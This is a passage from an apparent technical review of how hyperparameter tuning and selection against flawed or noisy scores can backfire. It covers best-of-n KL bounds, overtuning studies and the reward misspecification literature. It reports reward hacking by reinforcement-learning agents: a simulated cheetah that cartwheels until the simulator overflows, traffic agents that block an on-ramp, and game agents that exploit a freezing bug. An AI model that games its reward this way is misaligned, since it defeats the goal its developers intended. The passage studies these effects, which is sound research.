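In a group of tasks near simulated human hands, outcomes were worse with more candidates. Safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, while the share of attempts with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they showed the effect, and each figure rests on only 50 attempts, so the drop could be partly chance. A comparison on identical saved decisions gives firmer evidence. For each decision, the team selected the movement with the most progress among those the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, first from 5 candidates and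 then from 75. The selected movement was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. A filter based on the same predictions could not have removed these movements, because the simulator had predicted that they were safe.

### How far the winner moves from a random setting

Random search is a form of best-of-n selection. It draws n settings independently from a fixed distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often measure the strength of this selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the distribution of winners from the distribution of all draws. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the winners' distribution puts more weight on settings that are rare among all draws.

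For best-of-n, it depends only on n if no two draws tie. Let x be the fraction of all settings that the winner outscores. For a single random draw, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below x with probability xⁿ, so the winner's density is n·xⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·xⁿ⁻¹) over winners. Since the average of log x for the winner is −1/n, this comes to

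log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.4, 3.6 and 5.2 for 10, 100 and 500 settings. Each tenfold increase in the search budget adds at most about 2.3.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this popular formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is nearly exact when the search is unlikely to draw the same option twice, as in a random search over a solver with 10^86 settings. With few options, it can be far too high. A program with three on/off switches has eight settings, so if the tuner samples them evenly, the divergence cannot exceed log 8, or about 2.1, however long the search runs.

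The divergence measures how strongly the tuner selects, but not whether the selection improves the outcome. With 100 settings, the divergence is 3.6 in both models, but the expected true value is +1.77 in the model without flaws and −2.5 in the model with flaws.

Laidlaw and colleagues connect distance to harm by adding the correlation r between score and true value. They use a different measure, the chi-squared divergence χ², which penalises rare outcomes more heavily. Their theorem, with both gains in standard deviations, is

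gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

For best-of-n without ties, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). In the noise-only model, r is 0.71. Picking the best of 10 settings raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations, and χ² is 4.3, so the true value must rise by at least 0.11. For 100 settings, the bound allows a loss of up to 3.5. If we know only that the scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.71 with the true value, we can guarantee a gain for at most 12 settings. The actual result may be much better, as it is in the noise-only model, but we can't infer that from the correlation.

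The correlation between score and true value, measured on random settings, can also fail to reveal the danger. Suppose the flawed settings in the earlier example all score 6, which only about one sound setting in 90,000 exceeds. The correlation over the whole search space is still about 0.4, and an engineer who checked 50 random settings would have a 61% chance of seeing no flawed ones.

### Heavy-tailed errors

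The flaw in that example was a separate group of bad settings. Ordinary random errors can also make selection fail if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose a setting scores 10, and the score is the sum of its true value and an error. The setting could have a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error are both standard normal, their densities at x are proportional to e^(−x²/2), which makes the even split about 70 billion times as likely. A very high score is then good evidence of a very good setting. If value stays normal but the density of large errors falls only as 1/x⁴, the value of 0 with an error of 10 becomes about 17,000 times as likely as the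 even split, so the high score mostly indicates a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider options whose score exceeds a threshold and assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true values, the expected true value of these options returns to the average over all options as the threshold rises. If the errors are light-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. Drawing more settings has a similar effect to raising the threshold because the winning score rises with n, though the two are not quite the same.

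So with independent heavy-tailed errors, a very long search ends up no better than a random draw. For it to end up much worse, as in the example with a true value of −5, the errors and true values must be linked, so that the settings with the most inflated scores are also bad ones. A bug that saves time by skipping part of the search creates this link.

Dependence between the error and the true value can also make a search's outcome worse when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The score is unbiased at every true value. But as the threshold rises, nearly all the options above it are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and their expected true value tends to zero. A tuner could face something similar if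 middling settings made training unstable, so their results varied widely between runs, while the best settings gave steady results. Extra search can then do harm through noise alone, without any flaw in the score, and rerunning the leading candidates would help.

Limiting the KL divergence does not always protect against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score is heavy-tailed, some distribution of choices has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original distribution. For example, if five in every million choices score one million, they add 5 to the average, while the other choices barely change.

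It is less clear how often real scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from reward models for language models were mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that strong selection on such scores lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and quality are not independent.

Whether a tuner's score can have heavy tails depends on the type of score. Classification accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. A self-reported runtime has no such limit, and one solver reported a time close to minus infinity. Limiting the score prevents a single absurd value from dominating an average, but a flawed setting can still win because it only has to beat the best sound one.

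### Searches that learn from earlier results

The calculations for random search assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Bayesian optimisation, iterated racing and population-based training all use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so the formula log n − (n − 1)/n does not apply to them. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability still applies, because it does not depend on the path a search takes.

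An adaptive tuner changes the share of flawed settings among those it tries. Often a flaw affects a whole region of the search space, such as every setting that combines two particular options. A tuner that finds one high-scoring setting there will propose more like it. If adaptation raises the average share of flawed proposals from 1% to 5%, and the draws are otherwise independent, 100 proposals have a 99.4% chance of including at least one flawed setting. Random search needs about 500 proposals to reach the same risk. The search may also approach the flawed region gradually if the flaw slightly raises the scores of nearby settings.

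An adaptive tuner can also move away from a flaw. If the flawed settings are isolated and surrounded by poor ones, a tuner that concentrates on a promising region elsewhere may rarely try them. If 0.1% of its proposals are flawed, compared with 1% of random draws, then 100 proposals carry about the same risk as 10 random draws. The number of settings tried is therefore a poor measure of risk without information about where the tuner searched.

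Noise behaves differently because related settings often share their errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and on average the chosen option looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. Settings scored on the same validation set share some of their errors, as do close neighbours in the search space.

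The surrogate model in Bayesian optimisation can dampen noise, but it predicts the score, not the true value. If a flaw raises the scores of a whole region, neighbouring results are all high, and the model predicts high scores there with less and less uncertainty.

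## How often does tuning merely fit noise in the score?

Noise in the score makes the configuration a tuner selects look better than it is, but a longer search can still find a better configuration. Only experiments can show how often further search leads real tuning runs to select a worse one. In 1995, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones described "oversearching", in which programs that learned rules from data did worse on new cases after searching more exhaustively. Schneider and colleagues report that several later studies showed the effect on synthetic data or inferred it indirectly. They set out to measure it by reanalysing published tuning experiments that had recorded both validation error and error on separate test data.

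### Overtuning as a number

After t settings, overtuning is e(t) − m(t), where e(t) is the incumbent's true error and m(t) is the lowest true error of any incumbent so far. To compare tasks with different scales, Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest true improvement over the first setting that any incumbent achieved:

relative overtuning = (e(t) − m(t)) / (e(1) − m(t)).

In the review-classifier example, the tuner gained 3.0 percentage points and then lost 0.7 of them, so its relative overtuning is 0.23. A value of 1 means the whole improvement was lost, and a value above 1 means the final setting is worse than the first one tried.

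The gap between validation and test error can widen without any overtuning, as with the classifier that guesses. Overtuning also doesn't capture all the damage from noise, because it is measured only against earlier incumbents. Suppose the setting from round 3 of the review example had a true error of 9% but an unlucky validation error of 11.5%. It would never have become the incumbent, so overtuning would still be 0.7 points, even though the tuner had tried and rejected a setting 2.3 points better than the one it returned. Schneider and colleagues use a separate measure, test regret, which compares the final setting with every setting the tuner tried and would be the full 2.3 points here.

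A tuner that overtunes may still be the better choice. Schneider and colleagues imagine a procedure that tries only one setting, so it cannot overtune, and ends with a test error of 35%. They compare it with a ten-setting search that reaches 20% but finishes at 22%. The longer search overtunes by two points, but its final error is still 13 points lower than that of the one-setting procedure.

### Rates in seven collections

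The reanalysis covered seven public collections of tuning results. All of them came from random search or from a fixed grid of settings, which can be used to simulate random search.

| Collection | Models and data | Settings per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks, 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Neural networks, 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Minimal |
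| PD1 | Deep neural networks, 18 tasks | At least 1,300 | Minimal |
| reshuffling | 4 learning algorithms, 10 classification datasets | 500 | In over half of runs; above 1 in over 15% |
| WDTB | 8 learning algorithms, 45 datasets | About 400 | Most pronounced for classification scored by accuracy |
| TabRepo | 9 learning algorithms, 175 datasets | 30 or more | In over half of runs; above 1 in over 15% |
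| TabZilla | About 20 learning algorithms, 176 classification datasets | About 29 | Higher for neural networks than for boosted trees |

Across all seven, about 60% of runs showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning stayed below 0.1 in 70% of runs and below 1 in 90%. In the remaining 10%, the tuner returned a setting that did worse on test data than the first one it had tried.

These shares leave out about 38.5% of all runs. In those runs, no incumbent improved on the first setting's test result by at least 0.001 (0.1 percentage points of accuracy), so the denominator was zero or close to it. Leaving them out is reasonable for a ratio, but it makes the 10% hard to interpret as a failure rate, because in some of them the first setting was the best incumbent the tuner ever had, and any move away from it did harm. The share of all runs that ended worse than they began is between about 6%, if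 none of the omitted runs did, and about 45%, if all of them did.

Other features of the measurement push the rates upwards. The collections estimate true error from a finite test set, so m(t) is the lowest of several noisy numbers and tends to be too low. Two equally good incumbents will usually differ slightly in measured error, and the difference counts as overtuning whenever the later one is worse. A relative value above 1 can also be trivial in practice. If tuning could gain only 0.2 points of accuracy, a final setting 0.3 points below the best incumbent has a relative value of 1.5.

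The pooled figures also depend on which collections contributed the most runs. The three collections with the longest searches showed the least overtuning, which shows that the number of settings tried is a poor predictor of overtuning on its own. It doesn't prove that long searches are safe, because these collections also differ from the other four in their data and models.

These rates cover only settings that scored well by luck. A setting that exploited a flaw in the score would keep its advantage on the test data, so it would not count as overtuning.

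### What raises the risk

Schneider and colleagues looked for causes in the reshuffling collection, in which Nagler and colleagues had systematically varied the conditions in 2024. The collection combined four learning algorithms, three scores, three dataset sizes and four ways of splitting the data, with ten repetitions on each of ten datasets, for a total of 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. Schneider and colleagues used a regression model to estimate how each condition changed the odds of any overtuning.

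The learning algorithm mattered most. Elastic Net, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, overtuned least often. Compared with Elastic Net, the odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost and nearly four times as high for XGBoost, which both add up the predictions of many decision trees, and a little over three times as high for a neural network. For a typical dataset of 500 observations, scored by accuracy on a single split into training and validation data, the fitted model implies a 34% chance of some overtuning after 500 settings with Elastic Net and 72% with CatBoost. With 5,000 observations, the figure for CatBoost falls to 58%.

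A plausible reason that tuning fits noise more often with flexible learners is that their settings produce more varied models. The models' errors on the validation set then agree less, so the best score is more likely to reflect luck. But flexibility can't be the whole explanation. In 2021, Makarova and colleagues tuned Elastic Net, XGBoost and random forests on 19 datasets. Elastic Net, a linear model they trained with stochastic gradient descent, was the one whose test performance often declined as tuning continued.

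How the data were split had a smaller effect. The odds of overtuning were about 1.6 times as high with a single holdout split as with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, which averages each score over 25 splits. With a single holdout split, the search scores every setting on the same fifth of the data, so a setting that happens to suit those cases keeps its advantage throughout.

Runs that used accuracy as the score overtuned less often than runs that used log loss or ROC AUC, but they lost a larger share of their gains when they did overtune. Log loss also takes into account how confident each prediction was, and ROC AUC measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Accuracy runs may have overtuned less often simply because accuracy is a coarse measure. A holdout split of 500 observations leaves 100 validation cases, so accuracy changes in steps of one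 percentage point. A setting that is only slightly lucky will often tie with the best setting so far and fail to replace it.

Testing more settings also raised the odds of overtuning, quickly at first and then more slowly. The fitted curve peaks at about 380 settings and dips a little afterwards, but the dip is weak evidence of a real decline because the model used a quadratic curve, which has to turn somewhere. Going from 100 settings to 500 raised the odds of overtuning by about 45%. When overtuning did occur, its typical relative size was only about 12% larger.

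Schneider and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. With so many runs, even negligible effects pass a significance test, so the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values. The model also gives each condition the same effect regardless of the others, which is unlikely to be exactly right. For example, a second split may help a neural network more than a linear model.

### Random search against Bayesian optimisation

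A tuner that is better at lowering validation error might also be better at fitting the noise in it. Schneider and colleagues checked this by comparing random search with two Bayesian optimisers, SMAC and HEBO. Each run tried 250 settings and scored them by ROC AUC. The odds of any overtuning were about 21% higher with SMAC than with random search, and about 9% higher with HEBO. When overtuning occurred, its relative size was about 23% smaller with SMAC than with random search, and about 26% smaller with HEBO.

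The more capable tuners overtuned slightly more often but lost less when they did. Schneider and colleagues suggest that Bayesian optimisation may be better at finding settings whose excellent validation results carry over to new data. The surrogate model may also smooth out some of the noise and steer the search towards regions that are good throughout. Another possible explanation is that Bayesian optimisation gains more over its first setting, which makes the same absolute loss a smaller fraction of the gain.

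Test regret, which measures how far a tuner's final setting falls short of the best one it tried, partly supports the more favorable explanation. HEBO's regret was about 0.002 lower than random search's on a scale from 0 to 1, while SMAC's was not reliably different. But a tuner that tries only similar settings will always have low regret, because its final setting is compared only with others it tried.

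This evidence counts against the idea that a stronger tuner always exploits its score more, at least when the score's flaw is noise. It doesn't apply to systematic flaws, because a surrogate doesn't average them away.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the gap between validation and test results more closely, using tuners that chose the learning algorithm and data preparation as well as the hyperparameters. They ran random search and SMAC on 64 datasets, with 250 settings per run and 100 repetitions on each dataset. They split the gap into two parts. Selection-based overfitting comes from picking the luckiest of many settings, and it affects random search too. Adaptive overfitting arises when a tuner uses earlier results to decide what to try next, and so tends towards settings that happen to suit one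 validation set.

Schröder and colleagues isolated the adaptive part by averaging the gap over all the settings that a tuner proposed at a given step, whether or not any of them became the incumbent. If settings are chosen without regard to the validation data, their average gap is zero, however flexible the model, because good and bad luck cancel out over repetitions. If the average rises during the search, the tuner must be fitting quirks of the validation set. They found evidence of this for Bayesian optimisation on 41 of the 48 classification datasets. Datasets with more than two classes were less affected, as earlier theory had predicted, and the 16 regression datasets were surprisingly resistant.

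On 29 two-class datasets, the setting that Bayesian optimisation finally chose was on average 3.3 percentage points less accurate on test data than on validation data, with a median gap of 2.3 points. On the 19 datasets with more classes, the average gap was 2.9 points and the median was again 2.3.

One of these datasets, adult, had 500 validation cases and about 47,000 test cases. After 250 settings, the gap for Bayesian optimisation averaged 2.2 points. Test accuracy levelled off well before the end of the search while validation accuracy kept rising, so the later part of the search mostly raised the validation score and left the model's quality about the same. This fits with Schneider and colleagues' results, because a gap can keep growing without much loss of true performance.

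### Does more searching widen the gap?

*Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool* (Fabris and Freitas, 2019) tested auto-sklearn, which uses SMAC to choose and tune classifiers, on 17 datasets. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary, a gap between validation and test performance was common on datasets of 1,000 observations or fewer, but it did not correlate significantly with the number of settings SMAC tried. Schröder and colleagues later found, by contrast, that the adaptive part of the gap grew with the number of settings.

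The designs differ enough to explain the disagreement. Schröder and colleagues point out that Fabris and Freitas made only one run per dataset, which gives a very noisy measurement of a gap of two or three points. The tool also combined several of its best models into an ensemble at the end. Averaging models cancels some of their individual luck, which could hide an effect of longer searching on any one of them. Schröder and colleagues used 100 repetitions per dataset and no ensembles, so they had a much better chance of detecting the effect. Their result is stronger for a tuner that returns a single setting, but the older result may still be more relevant for a tool that returns an ensemble.

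The best-known evidence that reusing a test does little harm comes from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Teams can submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public test set, so they can adapt to it much as a tuner adapts to its validation set. The final ranking uses data they have not seen. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public scores. Schneider and colleagues report that Roelofs's team attributed poor results on new data more to differences between the datasets than to overuse of the test set. Schröder and colleagues cite similar findings for well-known image benchmarks such as ImageNet.

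These findings needn't contradict the tuning studies. Dwork and colleagues showed that, in theory, the risk of fitting noise grows with the number of adaptively chosen evaluations and shrinks as the validation set gets larger. A tuner that tries 250 settings against 500 cases is therefore at greater risk than a team that submits a few dozen models against many thousands. The Kaggle result is good evidence that repeated testing can be harmless, but it may not hold for a tuner with a small validation set and many trials.

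In all of these experiments somebody counted the settings, which often doesn't happen in everyday practice. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that people often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, and keep whichever gives the best result. They may not realise that this is tuning, so they neither report it nor allow for it when they evaluate the model. An engineer who compares ten preparations by hand and then runs a tuner for 100 settings on the best one has searched more widely than the tuner's log shows.

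Most measurements so far come from fairly small models and tabular data. *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026) applies the same two measures, the validation-test gap and overtuning, to language models fine-tuned for binary classification.

### Tuning to random seeds

A solver can also score well by luck. Many solvers make random choices that depend on a starting number called the seed, and the same setting can be fast with one seed and slow with another. Eggensperger and colleagues showed this with Saps, a solver that starts from a trial assignment and changes it step by step. They tuned it on a single problem, so only the seed differed between tuning and testing. SMAC scored each setting by the average number of search steps over 1, 10 or 100 fixed seeds. They then tested the chosen settings on 1,000 other seeds.

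With one seed, SMAC improved fastest and reached the best score, but the advantage did not carry over to new seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, it was slower, but its settings generalised better. The standard version of SMAC, which gradually adds seeds for the most promising settings, was fast and found the settings that generalised best.

A fixed seed makes this kind of luck easy to miss. The number of search steps for a given setting and seed is always the same, so an engineer who repeats the winning run will get the same score again, even though that score is weak evidence of how the setting performs in general.

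Larger samples don't always solve the problem. Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration*, used irace, a tuner based on iterated racing, to tune a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function by random variation and selection. Irace typically tried over 200 settings on each of 24 test functions, and the team ran each setting another 200 times. On some of the harder functions, the setting that irace returned performed at least 10% worse than the best one it had tried, and sometimes more than 20% worse. Part of this gap is an artefact, since the "best" setting owes some of its rank to luck in its own 200 runs. But losses this large are still surprising, because irace uses statistical tests to guard against noise in small samples.

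On one function, the cause was a small share of disastrous runs under every setting. If a setting fails badly in 5% of its runs, a sample of 15 runs will contain no failures 46% of the time, and the average will then look much better than it should. Even a sample of 50 will contain none about 8% of the time. When a tuner compares dozens of settings, at least one is likely to have had no failures so far. In simulations with 33 good settings, choosing by the average of 50 runs still lost 10% or more on some functions.

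### Tuning to the training problems

A solver's speed on its training problems may also be a poor predictor of its speed on others. Eggensperger and colleagues measured this by comparing how settings ranked by speed on the training problems and on the test problems. For the solver Clasp on N-Rooks, a family of puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard, the rank correlation was 0.99. Almost any setting that was faster in training was also faster in the test, so a tuner had little risk of choosing badly.

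For the solver Lingeling on a mixed set of industrial problems, the correlation was only 0.15. SMAC made Lingeling faster on the training set but not on the test set. The team had reconstructed an earlier benchmark whose designers removed the hard problems from the training set and used them as the test set. More training problems of the same easy kind would have reduced the noise but not this mismatch, so the failure is closer to a badly chosen score than to overtuning in the narrow sense.

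The contrast between 0.99 and 0.15 also overstates the difference between the two cases. The figure for Lingeling covers only settings that SMAC had already optimised, and similar settings are harder to rank than a group that includes very bad ones. For Clasp on another family of problems, which encode the search for certain binary sequences, training and test speed looked closely related across all the randomly drawn settings, but their correlation was only 0.42 among the best 20%. A tuner spends most of its effort choosing among good settings, so a high correlation over the whole search space can overstate how well training speed predicts test speed for those choices.

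On those binary-sequence problems, the tuned settings did worse than the default even on the full training set. SMAC had replaced its incumbent setting after trying the new one on only a few problems, which were not typical. With twice as many runs and five times the budget per run, SMAC achieved a slight improvement in training, but none of it carried over to the test problems.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem with seeds, because an agent's training run is random and repeating it can take a lot of computation. According to Schneider and colleagues, Eimer and colleagues reported in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How to Tune Them* (2023) that tuning on very few seeds often produces settings that do badly on seeds the tuner never used. Eimer and colleagues recommend keeping separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. This catches settings that scored well by luck,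 but not agents that have learned to exploit their reward.

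## Can tuning the training process produce agents that exploit their reward?

Tuning can make agents that exploit their reward more common, even though the tuner has no information about what they do.

Suppose the simulated racing car from the first section earns 100 points per episode by finishing the race and 300 by driving back and forth over one checkpoint. With a learning rate of 0.001, 5% of training runs produce agents that use the checkpoint trick, and with 0.003, 60% do. The average rewards are then 110 and 220, so a tuner that ranks settings by reward picks 0.003. The trick is encoded only in the trained agents' weights, so the tuner's log, which records just learning rates and average rewards, doesn't show it.

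Tuning makes the outcome worse here because one learning rate produces the trick more often than the other, and the trick earns more reward than finishing. If every setting produced the trick equally often, the reward would be just as flawed, but tuning would not make the outcome worse. Selecting among candidates and changing a model's weights can both make a rare error common, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats both as ways of optimising a flawed score.

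### The cartwheeling Half Cheetah

In the best-known case, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tuned an algorithm called PETS to make the Half Cheetah run. The Half Cheetah is a simulated two-legged animal in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use to compare learning methods.

PETS begins with one trial of random movements and trains several neural networks on the results to predict what each action will do. In the next trial, it samples many possible sequences of actions, uses the networks to predict their rewards, and samples again near the best ones. It carries out an action, then plans again. After each trial, it adds the new data and retrains the networks. A full run has 300 trials of 1,000 steps each.

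The team tuned hyperparameters that control how the networks train, such as the learning rate, and ones that control the planner, such as how many steps ahead it looks. They mostly tuned one group at a time. They compared random search, Hyperband, population-based training, and a version of population-based training that can backtrack to earlier successful agents. Random search ran 40 settings for 300 trials each, and the other methods had comparable budgets.

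The score was the average return, or total reward, of the three latest trials, and the reward was essentially forward speed. The team could have scored settings by how well the networks predicted movement, but earlier work had found that prediction accuracy could be a poor guide to the return.

The automatically tuned agents reached about ten times the final return of a baseline whose settings a human expert had tuned. When population-based training tuned the network hyperparameters, the five best agents had an average return of around 50,000, or 50 per step. If the reward is close to speed in metres per second, that is about 180 kilometres per hour, far faster than a real cheetah.

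Some of these agents had learned to cartwheel continuously, which built up much more speed than running. Some went so fast that the simulation stopped with a numerical overflow, meaning a number had grown too large for the computer to represent. The team cut off a method's learning curve once a third of its agents had stopped training for this reason. Overflows also occurred when the team reran the best settings, so the high scores were not just lucky runs.

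Backtracking preserved high returns more strictly than the other methods, but it kept agents from learning to cartwheel, the highest-scoring behaviour. An agent has to stumble before it can learn to cartwheel, and stumbling lowers the return at first, so backtracking replaced the agents that stumbled. The backtracking agents reliably learned to run fast instead, and most of them finished with returns near 10,000 when the planner was tuned.

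Zhang and colleagues present the result mainly as a success, an agent so good that it "breaks down" the simulator, although a figure caption also calls the unlimited speed a bug. Four members of the team were more critical in a later article, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), where they call the cartwheel an "exploitative" solution. They say researchers had come to rely on MuJoCo scores as a proxy for real-world performance, which left the field open to gaming. Lambert goes further in a still later post, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, describing the result as over-optimisation because the Half Cheetah was supposed to learn to run.

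A cartwheel is a legitimate solution if forward speed is the only standard, because the reward doesn't depend on gait. It is score exploitation if the goal was running, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe the task, or a movement that would work on a real robot. The overflow is harder to defend, because once the simulator's arithmetic fails, the recorded speed no longer measures any movement. It isn't clear how much of the return of 50,000 came from correctly simulated physics. Replaying the same movements in a more precise simulation would help settle this.

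The case is also weak evidence of how often tuning produces such behaviour, because Zhang and colleagues say only that "some" tuned agents cartwheeled and give no rates for tuned and expert settings. It does show that a tuner can select settings that produce an unintended behaviour, and that the tuner's developers can report the result as a record.

### Larger networks, longer training and finer control

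The Half Cheetah experiments had no separate measure of the intended objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) included one in each simulation. They trained agents on a flawed proxy reward, then evaluated them by a true reward that the agents had never received.

The study used four simulations, in which the agent drives some of the cars on a road network, tightens or relaxes social distancing during a COVID outbreak, plays the Atari game Riverraid, or gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. Some of the nine proxy rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a related quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and some covered only part of the road network.

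| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Drop in true reward | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
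| Riverraid | Too small a weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by factors of 100 to 10,000. In the five harmful cases, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain size. In the traffic simulation with speed as the proxy, cars controlled by small networks merged onto the highway by slightly slowing the others, while cars controlled by large networks stopped on the on-ramp, the same behavior that Laidlaw and colleagues later reported.

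Training time had a similar effect in Riverraid. When the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first improved both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. The table lists no drop for this proxy, presumably because larger networks didn't cause one. Whether a flaw in the proxy does harm can therefore depend on which setting is changed.

In the traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues varied the action resolution by rounding the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

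The experiments did not include a tuner, but their results suggest which settings a tuner would pick if it ranked them by proxy reward. In the five harmful cases, a tuner that could set the network size would tend to choose a large network, which would result in a low true reward. In Riverraid with the smoothness flaw, it would choose long training. In traffic, the proxy reward barely differs between coarse and fine control, so chance could lead the tuner to pick the more harmful option. These are inferences from experiments that mostly varied one setting at a time, and a tuner that changed several together might choose different values.

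The sudden shifts would make such a search hard to supervise. An engineer might check the agents with small networks, find that they merge properly, and allow the tuner to try larger networks. Agents with the next larger network could be the first to block the ramp, and the tuner would record this as an improvement.

A strong correlation between the proxy and true rewards does not reliably prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes for agents early in training and again for the best-scoring agents. It was lower for the best-scoring agents but usually still clearly positive, even in cases where the true reward had fallen.

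The other four cases show that more capable agents don't always exploit a flawed reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores rose too. A tuner that chose the network size by this proxy would probably have done no harm. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without flying.

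Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on whose objective is used. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as the expected cost to a poorer patient, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might consider the same treatment a success.

### Rewards that suit only one training setup

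Engineers often adjust the reward itself during development. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The paper also studies the effects of this practice.

The test used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent can move, eat or drink, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true objective is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

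The team chose these numbers from nine values and excluded combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of every action. They ranked the reward functions by the total time agents spent without hunger during training. Then they changed one hyperparameter and ranked them again.

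The new rankings had little relation to the old ones. Changing the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11. Over 1,000 repetitions, one reward function averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 hunger-free steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions, switching between four learning algorithms gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

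These correlations might have been higher if the team had kept the obviously bad reward functions, which would probably rank low in every setup. The ranking also favours fast learning, so a reward function that eventually teaches the right behaviour can still rank low. But the results suggest that a reward an engineer perfects under one setting may not work well after a tuner changes the learning rate.

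Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and hyperparameters for this task. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that another reward function they had tried did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was an average of only four extra hunger-free steps per 200-step episode, so 68% may overstate the practical problem.

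More seriously, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. With this reward function, an agent does better by staying at the water and drinking, which earns 0.3 points per step, than by making the long walk to the food, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible.

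As with the racing car, a tuner that scored settings by this reward would favour those that led agents to keep drinking. A tuner that scored them by time without hunger might even select an algorithm that optimised the reward badly.

### The penalty for departing from the original model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes answers to a prompt, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Many developers add a penalty based on the KL divergence between the current model and the original:

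objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model.

The hyperparameter β sets how strongly training restrains the model. A tuner that ranked settings by average reward alone would tend to push β towards zero, just as minimising the review classifier's training objective favours the weakest regularisation. This is an inference. However, very small values can make training unstable, which would lower the reward.

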